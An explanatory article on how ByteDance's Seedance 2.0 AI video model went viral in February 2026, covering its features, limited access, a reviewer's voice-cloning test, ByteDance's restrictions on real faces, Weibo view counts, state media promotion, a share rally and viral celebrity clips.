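# How Seedance 2.0 videos went viral in February 2026, and what creators and critics made of them

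## What Seedance 2.0 is and who could use it in February 2026

Seedance 2.0 is an artificial intelligence model that makes short video clips with sound. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, opened it to testers in China on 7 February 2026 and officially launched it on 12 February. Users describe a scene in text and can add pictures or footage for the model to imitate. The model then produces a clip of up to 15 seconds, which can include several camera shots, dialogue and music. Within days, people were posting clips on the Chinese microblogging platform Weibo and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Others shared them on X, where most viewers had no official way to make their own.

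### What the user puts in

The simplest method is text-to-video, which generates a clip from a written description (a prompt) alone. *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), the announcement from ByteDance's AI research team, ByteDance Seed, includes a prompt for a martial-arts duel in a bamboo forest. In the prompt, the camera pushes in between two fighters while the only sound is rain. Thunder cracks, they charge, and the footage shifts to slow motion as their blades meet and throw off a ring of water. The prompt specifies the camera work, timing and sound but includes no picture of either fighter, so the model supplies the faces, the forest and most of the choreography.

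A reference input is an image, video or audio file that the user uploads so that the new clip copies its face, motion, style or sound. In another of ByteDance's examples, the user supplies four images (a storyboard with its script, a character, a setting and some props) and refers to each by number in a prompt for a 15-second film. ByteDance allowed up to nine images, three video clips and three audio files. The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0*, a report from the test phase, described a limit of twelve files in total and a ban on realistic human faces in uploads.

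In video-to-video generation, the new clip takes its movement or camera work from reference footage. The Decoder describes a demonstration in which someone records a camera movement and the model reproduces it in a generated scene. Users could also swap a character in existing footage or have the model extend a clip past its last frame.

A fight that the model generated from a paragraph of text is much more impressive than the same fight copied from footage of stunt performers, but the two can look identical on a phone. Viewers could not tell which they were watching unless the person who posted the clip also shared the prompt and the files.

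### How the model works, and what ByteDance has kept to itself

ByteDance has disclosed little about Seedance 2.0's design. Its technical report of April 2026, by Team Seedance (2026), *Seedance 2.0*, consists almost entirely of an introduction and test results. It describes a "unified" architecture that generates picture and sound together, but does not disclose the network's structure, size or training data. The launch announcement also describes the design as "sparse" without explaining the term, which in this field usually means that only part of the network runs for any given calculation.

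The best guide to how Seedance 2.0 works is its predecessor. In a December report, *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), ByteDance described that version as a diffusion transformer with two branches. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that its developers have added to real clips. To make a new clip, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The transformer, the kind of network that removes the noise, relates each part of the clip to the others, so a jacket's appearance in the first second can constrain how it looks in the tenth.

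Seedance 1.5 pro generated picture and sound at the same time, with a separate branch for each and a joint module that passed information between them. Generating them together, instead of adding a soundtrack to a silent clip with a second tool, can make a footstep sound when the foot lands and lips move with the words. ByteDance then refined the model using selected high-quality clips and human judgments of its output.

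Seedance 2.0 is probably a diffusion transformer too, since Team Seedance presents it as a continuation of the same line of work, but the company has not confirmed this. The reseller Atlas Cloud calls it one, but a reseller's product page is weak evidence. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, the parameter count, and the training data and methods as undisclosed. The training data became the most contentious of these omissions, because Hollywood studios soon objected that ByteDance was using their copyrighted material.

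ByteDance says Seedance 2.0 can produce several shots, with cuts between them, in a single generation. The first version could already do this, and *Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the model's main features. Version 2.0 combined it with sound and a much wider range of reference files. Generating the shots together makes a character more likely to keep the same face and clothes from one shot to the next.

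An early user's post gives some idea of what this replaced. PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026) reproduces an X post from 7 February by an AI entrepreneur using the name YangGuang. YangGuang wrote that a business partner had spent a day failing to get a certain effect, and Seedance 2.0 produced it in five minutes. A hastily written prompt and one of the company's own characters had yielded a 15-second sword fight with shots, action and sound. Previously, the same job had meant trying one AI video model after another until one produced something usable, then editing the pieces together. This is only one delighted customer's account from the first day, but it compares Seedance 2.0 with the tools that people in the trade were actually using.

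ByteDance's Team Seedance conceded that the model has faults, including small deformations of bodies and objects, implausible motion in unusual cases, distorted audio, and lips that fall out of sync when several people speak in one scene.

### Fifteen seconds, at 720p

The launch coverage contained some wrong numbers, and a few are still repeated. ChatAI's *ByteDance Introduces Seedance 2.0 With Longer, Multi-Shot AI Video Generation* (9 February 2026) said the model could generate clips of up to two minutes at 1080p. Other press reports gave the resolution as 2K.

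Team Seedance says one generation can last 4 to 15 seconds, the same range The Decoder had already reported during the test. A Seedance 2.0 video that runs for a minute or more is therefore several generations joined together, either in an editing program or with the model's own extension function. Extension was the model's weakest reference task in ByteDance's own tests, where it followed instructions less well than Google's Veo 3.1. Making a longer film with Seedance 2.0 in February took a fair amount of selecting and cutting.

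Press reports gave different resolutions for Seedance 2.0, perhaps because the launch announcement of 12 February didn't state one. Team Seedance puts the model's native output, meaning what the model itself generates, at 480p and 720p. These labels count the pixels along the shorter edge of the frame. The version that ByteDance entered on a public voting site, and whose ranking it quoted in April, has "720p" in its name.

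It is unclear whether the launch reports were describing enlarged footage, but that is the most likely explanation for why their figures are higher than ByteDance's own. Atlas Cloud, for example, sells a version in which Seedance 2.0 generates video at 720p and a separate program, FlashVSR, enlarges it to 1080p or 2K.

According to the vendor Atlabs' blog post *Seedance 2.0 4K Is Here*, ByteDance added 4K output to Seedance 2.0 on 23 June 2026, and videos had topped out at around 1080p before that. The reseller APIYI lists 1080p for the standard version and 720p for the cheaper "fast" and "mini" versions. So a listing from the summer can correctly show a higher resolution than the model offered in February. On ByteDance's figures, the model produced the viral clips at 720p or less, and any higher-resolution copy had been upscaled.

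### Who could get in

ByteDance released the first Seedance in June 2025 and Seedance 1.5 pro in December. It began testing version 2.0 on Jimeng, its Chinese app for AI images and video, whose international counterpart is called Dreamina. Caixin Global (2026) dates the launch to Monday 9 February, when the entertainment industry and the stock market took notice, but YangGuang's post shows that at least some testers had the model on Saturday 7 February. ByteDance officially announced the model on Thursday 12 February. That same morning, *Seedance 2.0 signals big shift in AI sector* (Cheng, 2026) reported in *China Daily* that the model was still in limited testing.

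Reports also disagree about where testers could find it. The Decoder mentions only the Jimeng website, while ChatAI adds Jianying, ByteDance's Chinese video editor. Lu's article for the Chinese outlet Jiemian, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access*, lists Jimeng and the Doubao chatbot. The reports may differ because ByteDance widened the test during the week. PetaPixel, relying on the *South China Morning Post*, wrote on 9 February that only a few selected Jimeng users had access.

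Official access was limited to mainland China. Lu describes how people elsewhere shared guides to downloading the Chinese apps and getting past the restrictions, and asked one another whether an international version existed. Jimeng charges credits for each generation, and new users get only a few before they have to buy a membership. People began reselling credits and ready-registered accounts, and some sellers boasted of making more than $8,000 in two days. Nobody seems to have checked that figure, but the resale trade itself is a fair sign of demand.

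Even a Chinese account did not guarantee quick access. TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* reported in August that users were queuing for more than ten hours a day a week after the release. Once generation started, a multi-shot sequence with sound took roughly a minute, according to Cheng.

Few people had access to Seedance 2.0 in February, so most of those who commented on it, especially outside China, were reacting to clips that someone else had chosen. Their reactions are therefore limited evidence of how well the model usually performed. The Decoder wrote that ByteDance's own demonstrations were almost certainly the best of a larger batch, and that nobody yet knew how often the model reached that standard. Users' posts call for the same caution, because people generally don't upload their failures and a social media feed therefore doesn't show how often the model produces a superb clip.

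In March, with the studios' objections unresolved, ByteDance paused its plans for a global launch. At the end of the month it began a more cautious rollout through CapCut, the international version of Jianying. The rollout reached paying users in Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East, Japan, the United States and parts of Europe, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. CapCut blocked uploaded images containing real faces or copyrighted characters.

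On 14 April ByteDance opened the model's API in China and abroad, which let other companies' software use the model. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) gives the price as about 1 yuan per second of video. A full 15-second clip therefore cost about 15 yuan, or a little over two dollars, not counting failed attempts.

Seedance 2.0 is no longer ByteDance's newest model. The company promised Seedance 2.5 for early July, according to Caixin's *字节跳动将发布Seedance 2.5 增强生成时长和分辨率* (2026), and launched it on 31 July. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) lists the new model's limits as 30 seconds per generation, 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips, and says its architecture builds on version 2.0. Seedance 3.0 may follow in late December, according to a social media post by the film-maker Junie Lau cited in TechNode's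 *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026), but ByteDance has not announced it.

### The competition

Viewers in February mostly compared Seedance 2.0 with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, and Kling 3.0 from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that competes with ByteDance in their home market. Kuaishou had released Kling 3.0 only days before the Seedance test began.

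In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue both the Sora app and its API. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites reports that daily users had dropped from about a million at launch to under 500,000, that the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, and that OpenAI had moved Sora's computing power to coding and business products.

Veo 3.1 outlasted it. APIYI sells Google's model alongside Seedance 2.5, which puts it on the market after the end of July.

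Kling's position at the end of 2026 is less clear. Team Seedance judged Kling 3.0 the most balanced competing model in text-to-video, but that was ByteDance's own test, in April, before Seedance 2.5 existed. By then the closest challenger on the public leaderboards was Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, a newcomer that nobody outside Alibaba had been discussing in February.

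## Pan Tianhong's review video

On Monday 9 February, two days after testing began, Pan Tianhong posted a review of Seedance 2.0 on Bilibili that brought the model to a mass audience in China. Pan, known to viewers as Tim, founded and runs the video company MediaStorm. RealTime Mandarin's *Seedance 2.0 release causes anxiety in China's film industry and beyond* describes it as one of China's most popular channels for video production and tech reviews, with tens of millions of followers. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, which covers events up to the official launch on 12 February, reports that the review had "millions of views".

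Pan's opinion carried weight because his viewers already relied on him to judge equipment and footage. Unlike a company selling AI tools, he also had an obvious reason to hope that traditional film-making wasn't ending, since MediaStorm does the kind of work that a video generator might replace. However, his channel depends on views, so it did gain from a dramatic verdict.

### What Pan put in and what came out

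Pan's review included straightforward praise for the model's camera work. Pan generated fight scenes and noticed that the framing varied and the camera angle changed often, much as they would under a human director, according to CGTN (2026). Chinese commentators soon credited the model with "director's thinking", which they felt earlier models had lacked.

Pan then uploaded a photo of himself but no recording of his voice. The resulting clip showed him talking in a voice he recognised as his own. "The AI still knew what voice belonged to that face," CGTN quotes him as saying. RealTime Mandarin reports that the clip also had his speaking style and facial expressions.

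Accounts differ on whether Pan typed anything. CGTN quotes him as saying he gave the model no prompt or text, while RealTime Mandarin mentions a simple prompt that didn't include his name. The difference matters a little because even a few words about a technology presenter would have given the model a hint about how the man in the photo should talk.

The model also turned a picture of the front of MediaStorm's office building into a shot that moved round to the back and showed the car park, which reportedly matched the real one. Sixth Tone says the model needed only one photo to generate the voice, the office and a view of Pan from behind. Other reports don't make clear whether Pan used one photo or several.

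The view from behind is the least surprising of these results. A front photo shows a person's build, hair and clothes, so a model can infer the back of a jacket fairly well, but it can't infer the back of a building in the same way.

Pan called the results "terrifying". He told viewers that traditional film and television production had "entered a countdown to being swept away by an AI tsunami", and MediaStorm suggested that AI might eventually make video editors obsolete, as TechNode reported. The review raised fears about people's identities and about their jobs, and the voice test is mainly evidence for the first.

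### Where the voice came from

Pan thought the result "essentially confirms" that ByteDance had trained the model extensively on MediaStorm's videos, according to ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026).

This could happen because Seedance 2.0 generates picture and sound together, so in training it has to learn which sounds go with which images, such as the roar of an engine with a racing car. If many training clips show the same man talking, it can also learn to match his voice to his face. A photo of his face may then be enough for it to generate his voice, even without any information about who he is.

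The other possibility is that the model inferred a voice from the face. A photo gives a fair idea of someone's age and sex, and a model trained on many speakers can generate a voice typical of such a person, which might happen to be close to the real one. The best argument for this explanation is that nobody seems to have measured how closely the voices match. ECNS and CGTN describe the voice as close to Pan's, TechNode calls it nearly identical, and RealTime Mandarin calls it the same. All of these descriptions seem to rely on Pan's own judgment, and seeing his own face speak probably made the voice sound more like his to him.

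Inference from the face does not explain the car park, though. RealTime Mandarin quotes a Chinese passage that treats the shot as proof that the model understands physical space. But that understanding would only help the model generate a plausible back for the building. Showing the actual back would require footage of it or a very lucky guess. The match itself is again the weak point, because office car parks look much alike and the reports describe no careful comparison with the real one.

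Testers could help separate the two explanations by uploading photos of people who have never appeared in public videos and asking strangers whether the generated voices match. If the voices matched only for well-known people, training data would be the likely cause. No one is known to have run this test before ByteDance restricted the feature.

The February messages to users that the press quoted don't explain the voice. The nearest thing to inside evidence about the undisclosed training data came months later, in Cheng Zi's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, an article based on interviews by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. It reports that the Seedance team used almost no data from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and instead bought large amounts of film and television material. This is somewhat at odds with Pan's theory but doesn't refute it, because the article relies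 on unnamed sources and the team could have avoided Douyin but still used videos from Bilibili or copies that other people had reposted elsewhere.

Training on MediaStorm's footage is still the more likely explanation, mostly because of the building. But "confirms" is too strong, and so is "extensively", because a test like Pan's can't show how many of the company's videos the model learned from.

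### ByteDance restricts photos of real people

ByteDance set the first limits on Seedance 2.0 on the day of the review. That Monday evening, the tech blogger Lan Xi shared on Weibo a message that a ByteDance employee had posted in the company's official WeChat group for creators. The employee said that Seedance 2.0 had attracted far more attention than expected, that the team was urgently adjusting it, and that for now it would not accept material featuring real people as a main reference. "The boundary of creativity is respect," the employee added, in ECNS's translation.

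Jimeng and the Doubao chatbot also introduced a live identity check. TechNode reports that users had to record their own face and voice before the apps would create a digital avatar of them. Sixth Tone adds that the system blocked direct uploads of celebrities' faces. RealTime Mandarin gives a later date and reports that ByteDance locked photo uploads two days after the release and revoked test access on the mobile app, without an announcement. ByteDance may have tightened the rules in stages and explained them only to its creators.

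Sixth Tone presents the limits as a response to Pan's review, and the timing fits, but RealTime Mandarin considers the link unproven. ByteDance had other reasons to act. Douyin was filling up with AI remakes of films starring the Hong Kong comedian Stephen Chow, whose agent, Chen Zhenyu, publicly asked whether they infringed copyright. Zheng (2026), in *The Seedance 2.0 shockwave*, quotes Chen complaining that the platform seemed to let users make and publish such clips without oversight.

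The live check addressed the most obvious problem in Pan's test, that a stranger could have uploaded the same photo. It did not remove anything the model had already learned. If Pan was right about the training data, the model still linked his face to his voice, and users had only lost the easiest way to trigger that link.

The limits were still in place in April, when the reseller 302.AI tested the business version. The system refused a photo of the actor Tony Leung Ka-fai and pictures of fashion models for a handbag advertisement, even when the models' faces were AI-generated. That same month, ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, was selling a fuller version that could handle real people's likenesses under licence. Cheng Zi reports that clients had to sign an annual contract worth at least 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million, to get it. The ability to animate a real person, which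 had alarmed Pan in February, had become part of a premium package for production companies that held the rights.

### How the warning became publicity

Pan's warning worked as publicity because what made it alarming also showed that the product was good. A poor imitation of his voice would have seemed funny instead of alarming. Even viewers with no interest in AI models could immediately understand why a man might be disturbed to hear his own voice generated from a photograph, and many would have wanted to try it with a photo of themselves.

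People also left out Pan's warning when they repeated his verdict. Lu's article on the demand from foreign users quotes him only as saying that Seedance 2.0 could "change the video industry", next to Feng Ji's praise. Someone who first read Pan's opinion there would have taken it for an endorsement. The new limits probably made the model seem even more impressive, since the company had to switch off a feature for being too convincing.

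ByteDance doesn't seem to have planned this, if the employee's surprise at the attention was genuine. The publicity also had drawbacks. One Chinese commentator called the review a "public execution" of the platform. 302.AI, a reseller, believes public criticism from creators such as Pan helped delay the model's API, but the Hollywood studios' objections are a more obvious cause.

Sixth Tone gives Pan's review a large share of the credit for the model's fame in China, but its effect is hard to isolate. Clips had been circulating since the weekend, and on the same Monday another well-known figure recommended Seedance 2.0 even more strongly.

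### Feng Ji's praise and predictions

Feng Ji founded the Chinese studio Game Science and produced its hugely popular video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. On Weibo, he called Seedance 2.0 "the strongest video generation model on Earth at present, bar none", and said he was proud that it came from China. He posted this only two days into the Seedance test and four days after the release of Kling 3.0, the obvious Chinese rival.

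Like Pan, Feng added a warning to his praise. He expected realistic fake videos to become extremely easy to make, and thought existing systems for protecting intellectual property and reviewing content would face unprecedented challenges. He urged people to teach their families and friends to verify where a video came from, ECNS reports. Checking the source still works when viewers can't tell from the picture that a video is fake.

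Feng also predicted that the cost of making ordinary videos would gradually approach the marginal cost of computing power, meaning what it costs to run the machines for one more clip. In the passage that Zheng quotes, he says this would lead to "unprecedented inflation" of content and that traditional production companies would have to reorganise completely. Feng is comparing content to money, which loses value when it becomes easy to produce more of it. Zheng concludes from this that famous characters and performers will become more valuable, because viewers with too much to watch will pick what they recognise. The warning about fakes is based on the same fall in costs, since a forger pays no more for a clip than a film-maker does.

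By the spring, some figures were available to test Feng's prediction. According to Cheng Zi, ByteDance's price per second was nearly double that of comparable Chinese models. One press report put the gross margin at 70%, and several people in the industry guessed 90%, though Tan Daize, the head of Volcano Engine, said the true figure was not that high. At a 70% margin, customers pay more than three times what the service costs to supply, and at 90% they pay ten times. Prices were therefore probably still well above the cost of computing. But Feng had only said "gradually", and even at ByteDance's price a minute of generated video cost less than $10, not counting failed attempts. Producers told 36Kr that they paid the premium because Seedance 2.0 had no real rival, so a strong competitor could bring the price down.

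## The Weibo hashtags and the Kanye West palace drama

By the official launch on 12 February, the Seedance 2.0 topic on Weibo had more than 70 million views, according to Sixth Tone. A Reuters report from the same day, carried in Hong Kong by The Standard (2026), refers more vaguely to tens of millions of clicks on related hashtags. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count many of the same clicks twice. They are the best available measure of the model's spread inside China in its first week, but they don't reliably show how many people watched a clip.

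### What 70 million views means

Each hashtag on Weibo has a page showing how many times posts with that hashtag have been viewed, so one person who reads ten posts can add ten views. Posts count whether or not they contain a video, and the total can include views of a news item about copyright as well as a clip of cats fighting Godzilla, one of that week's popular subjects.

In *2024微博用户消费趋势报告* (2024), a report on its users' spending habits, Weibo claimed 257 million daily users. Seedance's 70 million views average about 12 million a day over the six days from 7 to 12 February. Even if each view came from a different person, Seedance would have reached less than 5% of Weibo's daily users on an average day.

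The real share was probably lower, because view totals can far exceed the number of viewers. Chen reported in *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026) that China's televised Spring Festival Gala on 16 February had 677 million viewers and 13.5 billion online views. At that ratio of about 20 views per viewer, Seedance's 70 million views would represent 3.5 million people. This is only an illustration, since the gala's figures cover television and many online platforms.

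The gala's online total was nearly 200 times Seedance's, but the gala was the biggest media event of the year. A fairer comparison would use the view counts of other Weibo hashtags from February 2026, which press reports rarely gave. Koetse (2026), in *China Trend Watch*, rounded up what Chinese social media users were discussing the week after the launch. The list includes the gala, the Winter Olympics, a disputed religious procession in Guangdong and the rising price of hiring a pretend boyfriend for the holiday, but not Seedance. This is weak evidence that the model was one popular topic among many, because Koetse mostly chose holiday stories.

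Weibo's numbers have been inflated before, too. Years before Seedance, the platform stopped displaying exact share and comment counts above one million to discourage fakes. At the time, the two leading celebrities on one Weibo popularity chart each had posts with more than ten million shares, according to the South China Morning Post. Sixth Tone reported that the cap did not apply to government or media accounts, which Weibo considered credible.

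A hashtag's popularity also depends partly on Weibo itself. The platform publishes a Hot Search List of about 50 trending hashtags, and a place on the list brings a hashtag still more readers. Cui and Kertész (2023), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, give the formula that Weibo published for its ranking:

H = (S + D + R) × I

Here S is search volume, D is the amount of posting and reposting, R is the number of reads, and I is the rate at which people interact with the hashtag's results page. A hashtag that many people see but ignore should therefore rank below one that they discuss.

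Cui and Kertész recorded the list every five minutes for about four months in 2020 and found patterns that the formula could not easily explain. Some hashtags seemed stuck at one of four ranks, and hashtags about international politics were unusually common at three of them. Since 2021 Weibo has also kept a place above the ranking for "positive energy" topics, which often promote good news. There is no evidence that Weibo gave the Seedance hashtags this kind of help. But a patriotic hashtag about a Chinese technology success is an obvious candidate for it, so the view count can't be treated as a pure measure of spontaneous interest.

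### The palace drama

Reuters singled out a two-minute palace drama set in imperial China, which had about a million views on Weibo. It stars the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, and his ex-wife, the reality TV star Kim Kardashian, both speaking and singing in Mandarin. RADII's *AI Gone Wild* describes Ye storming into a room where Kardashian is surrounded by copies of the rapper Travis Scott and the streamer iShowSpeed. Ye later sings a classic Chinese song.

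Much of the joke depends on the genre. Chinese viewers have grown up with television serials about imperial court intrigue, so they would have recognised the setting at once and seen how badly the cast fitted it. RADII mentions another clip that works in a similar way, in which the Snowman King, the mascot of the Chinese drinks chain Mixue, fights robots representing Luckin Coffee and Starbucks.

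Neither Reuters nor RADII names the person who made the palace drama, and nobody seems to have published an account of how they made it. Seedance 2.0 generates at most 15 seconds of video at a time, so two minutes of video requires at least eight generations. The maker probably needed more, because some attempts fail and an editor rarely uses every second of the rest.

Using the same reference pictures each time would have made it easier to keep the cast recognisable across eight or more generations. The maker may have finished before ByteDance restricted photos of real people on 9 February, found a gap in the new rules, or typed the celebrities' names instead. The song posed a different problem, because the model generates new sound with each clip and an uploaded audio file could last no more than 15 seconds. The maker could have laid a single recording over the finished shots, but this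 is a guess.

Other users' experiences suggest roughly how much money and time the palace drama took. One user made a two-minute science-fiction short for 330.6 yuan, or about $45, according to Asia Society's *China 5*. Tang, a professional AI video creator who works closely with Jimeng, told Sixth Tone that a one-minute video now took about half a day instead of three or four days. At that rate, the two-minute palace drama would have taken an experienced creator about a day. That is remarkably fast for a costume drama of that length, but it is much more work than the "few prompts" in the Reuters report suggest.

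A million views is good evidence that people enjoyed the palace drama, but weaker evidence that they found it convincing. A slightly wrong face matters less in a comedy sketch and may even make it funnier. Hardly anyone knows what Ye would sound like speaking Mandarin, so viewers had no real voice to compare with the generated one.

### State media join in

State media began promoting Seedance within days of Pan's review. The state-owned *Beijing Daily* started a hashtag that Reuters translated as "from DeepSeek to Seedance, China's AI has succeeded". Reuters included it among the hashtags with tens of millions of clicks, so some of the clicks that foreign readers saw as a sign of public excitement were on a state newspaper's slogan.

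On 11 February the *Global Times*, a nationalist state-backed newspaper, published an editorial about the model. It presented Seedance as a product of national planning, China's huge market and the push for technological self-reliance, which President Xi Jinping had called for on a visit to a Beijing technology park two days earlier. It also claimed, without offering evidence, that government data policy had supplied Seedance with varied, high-quality training data. But it conceded that China still lagged behind the world's best in computing hardware.

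The English translation is more boastful than the Chinese original. The English text, republished by the Shanghai Municipal Information Office as *Seedance 2.0 showcases both the ‘fertile ground’ and the ‘highlight moments’* (2026), says Seedance and similar products have "gone even further" than DeepSeek and set off a wave of admiration for China in Silicon Valley. The original, Global Times' *Seedance 2.0展现中国AI“厚土”与“高光”* (2026), has no equivalent of "gone even further". It says only that there was such a wave for a time, and it puts the word for admiration, which can also mean envy, in quotation marks. Reuters quoted the English version.

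One of the editorial's claims was wrong, or at least very misleading. The *Global Times* wrote that ByteDance had released Seedance 2.0 at home and abroad at the same time, and pointed to a trial page in nine languages besides Chinese. Five days later, the model was still available only in China, according to the Associated Press report *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026).

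The state broadcaster CCTV followed on 15 February with *ByteDance's new AI video model goes viral, empowering content creation* (2026), a one-minute item from CCTV+, its service for outside media. The item combines generated clips with praise from two unnamed residents and the head of ByteDance's cloud division, who says that some foreigners were bringing translation software to learn how to use the model. It mentions neither copyright nor the restrictions on real faces. CCTV+ barred this version from use in mainland China, so the intended audience was abroad.

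Foreign approval was also a large part of the Chinese coverage. Huanqiu's *中国AI为何再次令世界惊艳* ("Why Chinese AI has amazed the world again") relies on comments from Elon Musk, unnamed Americans in the industry and a German technology blogger. Reuters used the *Beijing Daily* hashtag and the *Global Times* editorial to convey the mood in China.

The first clips and Pan's review appeared before both the editorial and the CCTV item, so state media amplified a success that had already begun.

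### How far the DeepSeek comparison holds

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek caused a worldwide sensation in early 2025 with its language model R1. The Chinese press soon began writing about "the DeepSeek moment", which the Shanghai Municipal Information Office's *In the slipstream of DeepSeek, China AI 'tigers' and 'dragons' bask* (2025) describes as a tipping point in the global recognition of Chinese AI companies. The phrase spread abroad too. In Israel, Ynetnews' *China delivers another ‘DeepSeek moment’* applied it to Seedance, calling this one a DeepSeek moment for Hollywood.

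The comparison is fair as far as reputation goes. Both models surprised foreigners who had assumed that American companies were comfortably ahead, and both arrived around the Spring Festival, when hundreds of millions of Chinese people spend long hours on their phones. The timing in 2026 was almost certainly deliberate. Asia Society describes many companies competing for attention before the holiday, with Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba spending billions of yuan on cash giveaways to attract people to their AI apps.

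The comparison is much weaker on economics. R1 alarmed investors because it suggested that a small company could train a leading model cheaply, and Reuters recalls that DeepSeek's models caused a "systemic shock". ByteDance is one of the largest technology companies in the world, and it has not claimed that Seedance was cheap to train. It seems to have been aiming for size rather than low cost. Cheng says that at the end of 2025 Zeng Yan, the head of the Seedance model, told her manager she wanted to try training one with at least 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. It isn't clear which version she had in mind.

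DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and run it on their own machines, whereas Seedance 2.0 was a closed product. That makes it a poor example of the enthusiasm for open source that the *Global Times* praised in Chinese companies in the same editorial. Cheng's article on Seedance's later success compares it with Anthropic's Claude instead, as AI that makes money.

Like R1, Seedance challenged American products, but only in video. In May the state-run Science and Technology Daily's *China Pulls Ahead in AI Video Race* (2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies had overtaken their American rivals in video generation, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still led in language models. By then OpenAI had announced its withdrawal from consumer video, so the claim of a Chinese lead was better supported than it had been in February, but the *Beijing Daily* slogan that "China's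 AI has succeeded" was still far too broad.

### The share rally

Investors reacted before the official launch. Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026) reported a surge in related Chinese shares, and Asia Society put the gains at up to 20%. According to an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page, shares in the digital publishers COL Group and IReader, for example, rose by the maximum their exchanges allow in one day on Monday 9 February and continued to climb on Tuesday.

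ByteDance, which made Seedance, has no publicly traded shares, so investors who were excited about the model bought shares in businesses that own stories instead. GMT8 Press' *Huatai Securities* (2026) gives one brokerage's reasoning. Huatai compared earlier video generation to opening a blind box, a toy sold in packaging that hides which one is inside. It thought Seedance had made the process controllable enough for regular production of animated and short dramas, and that the owners of existing stories and characters would gain because they could turn them into video more cheaply.

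This is close to Zheng's argument that familiar characters become more valuable as content becomes abundant. But a brokerage has an interest in giving clients reasons to trade, and two days of rising prices don't test the theory. The rally is better evidence of how quickly the excitement reached investors than of how good the model was. AI video did at least have paying customers, as Kuaishou's Kling had earned more than $20 million in December, according to the Caixin digest.

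### Doubts inside China

Some Weibo users worried about authorship and copyright, and the Stephen Chow clips raised both issues. One clip placed the comedian beside the American basketball player Kawhi Leonard in a scene from *Fight Back to School 2*, using both the film and the two men's likenesses. Chow's agent asked whether such clips were infringing, a question that covered both the studio's rights and Chow's own likeness. Authorship was also hard to assign, because whoever wrote the prompt had the idea for the joke, but the model generated most of the performance, and the audience already knew the character from someone else's work.

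The model made Tang's short videos quicker to produce, but she worried that it also reduced the value of the technical knowledge she taught on a second account. She called it a "double-edged sword" and told Sixth Tone that creators would now need distinctive identities and stronger characters or stories. Sha Lei, an AI professor at Beihang University in Beijing, defended ByteDance's limits on using real people's likenesses as a necessary safeguard.

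The government was policing AI content while its newspapers were celebrating Seedance. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced that it had removed more than 540,000 pieces of illicit AI content from Douyin, WeChat and Weibo and acted against more than 13,000 accounts, according to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*. The campaign, timed for the run-up to the Lunar New Year, targeted unlabelled and "garbage" material. Most of the removed items were probably made with older tools, since Seedance had only just appeared.

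Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI-generated videos to carry a visible label at the beginning and end and a machine-readable tag in the file. ChinaTalk found many videos with no label and noted that ByteDance was promoting downloads without watermarks. Competing platforms have little reason to be the strictest, and the government wants AI video to help online shopping and entertainment grow. ChinaTalk dismisses the campaign's 540,000 removals as well under 1% of a day's uploads, but its comparison uses TikTok and Meta, which the Chinese regulator doesn't regulate. The number is small, but it doesn't show what share of China's AI videos the campaign caught.

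ChinaTalk's writer also got the impression that Chinese social media users are more hopeful about AI video than the gloomy commenters on Western platforms. Clips that set ancient Chinese civilisation in futuristic cities were common, which the writer took as a sign of eagerness about what people might build. The writer admits that similar videos may appear in Western feeds they don't see. Chinese platforms also remove much political criticism, which could make the public mood seem more hopeful than it is.

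No known survey compares Chinese and Western attitudes to AI video in particular, so this remains one observer's impression. The palace drama's popularity fits that impression, but Pan and Feng had both expressed alarm as well as praise. Koetse also found gala viewers who complained that the robots were "overdone" and preferred the veteran performers.

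## The LeBron James clips, Elon Musk's reply and the spread outside China

The clips that spread abroad needed less explaining than the Kanye West palace drama, which was funniest to people who had grown up with Chinese court serials. ChinaTalk's writer most liked a trend for "people making videos of themselves cooking Lebron James", the American basketball star.

### Beating LeBron James

"Cooking" here is basketball slang for thoroughly outplaying an opponent. Other reporters describe clips of basketball, not of preparing food, though an AI video could show either. Lu mentions one in which a schoolboy dunks on James, and EssentiallySports (2026) describes another in which a young girl dribbles past him and goes up for a lay-up.

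It is harder to confirm that people were making videos "of themselves", because neither Lu nor EssentiallySports identifies the children or says who made the clips. The easiest way for users to put themselves in a game against James was to upload their own photo. ByteDance limited the use of real faces on 9 February, so these clips were easy to make for only a few days.

In the basic format, an ordinary person or a pet beats a star. Lu also mentions pets dunking on NBA players. Viewers know the star should win, so the joke works without dialogue or a caption, and a single dunk fits into 15 seconds.

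James was an obvious target because he already appeared often in AI videos. 404 Media reported in 2025 that he featured in many of the most popular "brainrot" clips on Instagram, which are deliberately absurd and often crude. People made them with a tool called Interlink AI and shared detailed guides to generating James in particular. Some of the clips depicted sexual violence, so showing him losing to a schoolgirl is mild by comparison. James's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter to FlickUp, the company behind the tool. FlickUp's founder said the company had removed all realistic depictions of people within 30 minutes of receiving the letter, according to EssentiallySports.

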